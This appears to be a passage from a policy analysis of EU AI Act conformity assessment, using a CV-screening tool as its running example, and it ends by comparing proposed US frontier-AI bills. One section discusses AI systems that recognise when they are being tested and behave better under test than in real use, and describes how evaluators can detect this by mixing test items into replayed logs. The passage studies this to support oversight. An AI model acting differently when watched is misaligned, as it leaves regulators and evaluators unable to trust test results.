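The accuracy requirement is the only performance standard among the seven requirements, and the company picks the measure, the test data and the required level. Carmakers gamed the European emissions test even though they didn't write it, so AI companies will probably find it easier to game tests they design themselves.

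The company also needs a quality management system. The amendments let most small and medium-sized firms use a simplified version, which was previously open only to the smallest firms. If the company built its tool on another firm's general-purpose model, the two must sign an agreement on the information and technical access the company needs to comply.

The company then assesses its own hiring tool through a procedure called internal control, "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", according to the text of the Act on Springlex, a website of legal texts. Under *Annex VI*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the company verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, that the technical file shows the tool meets the requirements, and that the tool's development and monitoring match the file. It signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers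 the tool before selling it. It must keep the file for ten years, but no one outside the company is required to read it.

The retailer must also follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the rankings, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

After the sale, the company must collect data on the tool's performance under a monitoring plan. The Commission once had the power to impose a single template for these plans. The amendments instead require it to publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, so that each firm can tailor its monitoring. That's reasonable for the firm, but plans in different formats will make it harder to compare tools, which is the main thing a regulator would want to do with the data.

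If the company learns of a serious incident, it normally has 15 days to report it to the national authority. Serious incidents include deaths, serious injuries, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as laws against discrimination.

But somebody has to notice the discrimination first, and an applicant who never hears back doesn't know what the tool did. Suppose the tool passes 25% of men and 20% of women. An analyst needs about 1,100 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, so a retailer filling ten jobs will probably never see it. The company that sells the tool could see it if its customers shared their data, but it has nothing to report if it doesn't look. The Act lets it process sensitive data such as ethnicity when it can't check for bias any other way.

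### Notified bodies, and AI inside other products

Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition software, can assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, a notified body assesses their quality management system and technical file (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 43*).

AI in a regulated product goes through the product's existing assessment procedure. If a maker adds AI to an X-ray machine, the notified body that assesses the device also checks the AI against the Act's requirements. It can ask for the training data and run its own tests if the maker's tests don't convince it. The amendments also require the notified body to check the AI quality management system and audit it periodically.

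Outside assessment is the strongest of the procedures, but not every product has to undergo it. Some sector laws let a maker skip it by following harmonised standards, as toy law does in many cases. A maker can still do so for a toy that contains high-risk AI, provided the maker also follows harmonised standards that cover all the AI requirements. Industrial machinery is no longer covered by this part of the Act. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

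For a small group of systems, the EU has gone partway towards Gujarat's audit reform. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, now supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems inside very large online platforms. If one of these needs an outside assessment, the Commission, instead of the provider, chooses the notified body that does it, and can take the job away from a body that does it badly. But the provider still pays the assessor directly, and the Act doesn't provide for unannounced repeats of the assessor's tests. The group is small because hiring tools and most other listed uses never need an outside assessment, and national authorities still supervise AI in regulated products.

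### The dates and the missing standards

The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply in August 2026. They will now apply to these stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed them because the standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

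A system already on sale when its compliance date arrives stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers later copies of the same model. If the CV company launches in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, it can keep selling to private employers without ever doing the assessment. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption gives firms a reason to leave a flawed design as it is. Device makers told the FDA in 2011 that its rules had a similar effect.

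How firms comply will depend heavily on the harmonised standards, and so far there is only one, EN 18286, which covers quality management systems. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced in July that they had published it, and their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it. It took legal effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

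Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives the status of the other standards in July. Drafts on risk management, logging and cybersecurity were out for public comment, but drafts on bias and data quality had not reached that stage. So the finished standard covers how a firm organises its work, while the standards that bear most directly on how a CV tool treats women or older applicants are among the furthest behind.

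The standards bodies have also been hurrying. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional measure that lets an AI standard skip its final vote if the public consultation goes well, leaving comments for the next version. An early standard could therefore be published with known objections unresolved. The Commission could catch problems, because it reviews each standard against the Act before giving it legal effect (European Commission, *General FAQ*). On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to ensure more openness in how these standards are written (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

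### Scoring the three routes

The design features that seemed to separate real improvement from paperwork in other industries are unevenly spread across the Act.

| Feature | CV tool, self-assessed | Face recognition with a notified body | AI in a medical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker the firm neither chooses nor pays | No checker before sale | Mostly no; the Commission picks the body for some systems | No |
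| Random repeat checks | Authorities may do them, with no minimum | Authorities may do them, with no minimum | Surprise audit at least every five years, by the same body |
| Measurement in real use | By the provider | By the provider | By the maker, including clinical data |
| Known failure and remedy | Failure partly known, remedy disputed | Errors well understood and easy to measure | Depends on the device |
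| Liability after sale | Weak | Weak for wrongful matches | Strong for injuries |

All three routes leave firms a lot of freedom over method. In the earlier model of a firm with two ways to pass, when checks are weak, that freedom mostly rewards results that look good, so it benefits the public least in the self-assessed route.

National authorities have the powers to do better than this record, since they can inspect without warning, obtain samples under a cover identity and, under certain conditions, see source code. The AI Office has similar powers for the systems it supervises. Repeat checks should take much less work for software than for chimneys, because an authority can run the same version of a CV tool on ten thousand applications in an afternoon. But the Act sets no minimum number of checks, and authorities with too few staff tend to do few of them.

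Penalties alone won't make up for this. For breaches of the main duties, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and small firms face whichever is lower. The amendments extended this lower cap to firms with fewer than 750 employees, subject to financial limits (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). Suppose the CV company has a turnover of €10 million and proper bias testing would cost €50,000 a year. The largest fine is then €300,000, so testing saves money only if the chance of getting caught in a year is above one in six. An authority can also take the tool off the market, and if the company stood to lose all €10 million in sales, a one in 200 chance of that would be enough to justify testing. That threat is likely to matter more than the fine, much as the threat of closure prompted Gujarat's dirtiest plants to act.

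### Where the comparison with cars and stents breaks down

The CV company can replace the model behind its tool overnight, whereas a car is still the same car a year after it is sold. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but not for changes that the provider planned and described in its original file. If the tool is self-assessed, the provider also does the new assessment itself. A notified body's certificate can last up to four years for a biometric system and five for AI in a product, and a provider may want to replace the underlying model several times in that period. Outside assessors therefore have to record which version they tested, and their results go out of date faster than crash test results do.

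AI systems also fail in ways that their makers haven't thought of. Experience with stents and other implants suggests that checking before sale is most valuable for such products, but the checks that worked were large trials in patients, not reviews of files. Tests can also miss rare errors. If a tool handles 3,000 test applications without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 (with 95% confidence), which would mean 5,000 serious errors across five million applications. A trial in which some employers get the tool and others don't would be the closest equivalent to a stent trial. The amendments widened the opportunity to test high-risk systems in real conditions before sale, but the Act doesn't require such testing.

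Some AI systems may recognise when they are being tested. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect laboratory tests, but a general-purpose model might notice signs of testing without anyone intending it, a risk Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 report. Mistaking a real situation for a test is also dangerous, as Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents showed.

A CV-screening tool built on a large language model could perhaps tell a test from real work, which a simple keyword-scoring program can't do. Evaluators often test for bias by submitting pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name, and such a pair looks nothing like a normal pile of applications. To check whether the tool behaves differently under test, an evaluator can replay real applications from the logs with altered ones mixed in, much like testing a car's emissions on the road, and compare the results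 with those of the obvious test. If the tool shows clearly less bias on the obvious test, a conformity file based on that test is weak evidence of how the tool treats real applicants.

### What a file is good for

The best defence of documentation is that it was meant to give authorities something to check and injured people evidence to use in court, not to improve the product directly. A firm that expects a judge to read its risk analysis may write a more honest one, or it may write less down.

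The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes that defence fairly strong for some kinds of AI. It applies to products, including software and AI, put on the market after 9 December 2026. A maker must compensate people harmed by a defective product even if the maker wasn't careless, including when the defect comes from its own updates.

A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court makes the same presumption if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. A medical AI company that failed to keep logs could therefore lose a case partly for that reason.

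The directive does little for the rejected job applicant. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and destroyed personal data, but not discrimination or lost earnings on their own. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI but withdrew it in 2025.

An applicant can still sue the employer for discrimination, and the employer must disprove it once the applicant shows facts that suggest it. Those facts are hard to get. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Galina Meister, an engineer whom a German company had rejected twice, had no right to learn whether it had hired somebody else, though a court could take the company's silence into account. The AI Act helps somewhat, because equality bodies can now obtain a system's documentation through the authority that supervises it. The CV tool's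 documentation is therefore useful mainly if equality bodies have the staff to request and understand it.

### Predictions, and what would prove them wrong

If authorities don't repeat providers' tests, the quality of a self-assessed system's file will be a poor guide to how often the system goes wrong, though probably better than none, as FDA inspections were for recalls. Researchers could test this prediction by grading a random sample of files and having an independent laboratory test the same systems. If the best-graded quarter had at least a third fewer faults than the worst-graded quarter, the prediction would be wrong and internal control would deserve more credit than the record suggests.

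Where nobody repeats the tests, providers' accuracy figures will also be too high. Auditors in Gujarat erred mostly in their clients' favour. Honest measurement errors go both ways, so if outside tests of 100 tools, using the same versions, come out worse than the providers' files for only about 50 of them, providers are measuring honestly.

Monitoring after sale will be more informative than the initial assessment, provided that authorities collect comparable data and act on it. For software that changes often, this is the safest of the predictions. It would be wrong if providers' pre-sale tests predicted faults in the second year as well as data from the first year of use did. The number of incident reports will be a bad measure of how well either one works, as it is for medical devices. Hiring tools will probably generate few reports even if they discriminate often, because rejected applicants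 can't see the fault, while patients can often see that a diagnosis was wrong. If outside tests found that hiring tools had fewer faults than medical ones, the low count would be accurate.

Firms will rush to launch stand-alone systems in the months before 2 December 2027 and then avoid calling their later changes significant. It would be evidence against this prediction if launches were spread evenly through 2027 and early 2028, or if firms redesigned exempt tools as often as new ones. The incentive to avoid significant changes may be weak for tools built on general-purpose models, because the developers of those models retire old versions and force a change anyway.

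Outside assessment of AI in products will reduce recalls mostly where the notified body runs its own tests. To check this, researchers would need to compare devices of similar risk, because notified bodies will probably test the devices they doubt most. If devices assessed only on paper were recalled no more often than similar devices that the notified body tested, the tests would have added little.

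The EU also seems more likely than not to postpone the rules for AI in products again. Notified bodies that already work under other product laws must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, only about six months before the rules are due to start on 2 August 2028. A similar step left notified bodies scarce under the medical device rules, and lawmakers had to give manufacturers more time. The prediction fails if the rules start on schedule and manufacturers can get assessments without long queues.

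The exemption for older systems could help researchers find out whether conformity assessment improves AI systems. Tools sold to public employers must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, while unchanged tools that only private employers buy are exempt. If both groups had similar faults in the years before 2030, a difference-in-differences comparison could show what effect the assessment had. The comparison would need independent tests of both groups from well before the deadline, and nobody has announced any. It would also be less clear where companies sell the same tool to both kinds of employer.

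### What Congress would do differently

The American proposals concern the most advanced general-purpose models, which the EU's high-risk procedure mostly doesn't cover. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who evaluates | Main powers |
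|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Tests before internal or public use; binding safety standards; power to block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

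The SAFE AI Act comes closest to fixing the problem that recurs from Gujarat's auditors to Europe's notified bodies, because a company could neither choose nor dismiss its evaluators. The evaluators would also test the models themselves. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The draft also covers two gaps in the EU's approach by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties and by letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

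Evaluators who work inside one company for years could relax their standards as they become familiar with it, as FDA investigators may have done after repeat visits to the same factory. Moving evaluators between companies would be a cheap precaution, but there are few companies to move them between.

The value of the other two bills depends on who would select and pay the verification organisations. The original FRONTIER Act, from July, already relied on independent audits, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). If developers hire their own verifiers, the bills would repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The White House is already moving towards having developers hire their own auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31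 December to hire external safety auditors.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could start issuing emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the bill in January, the embedded evaluators would probably not begin work until the middle of 2028.
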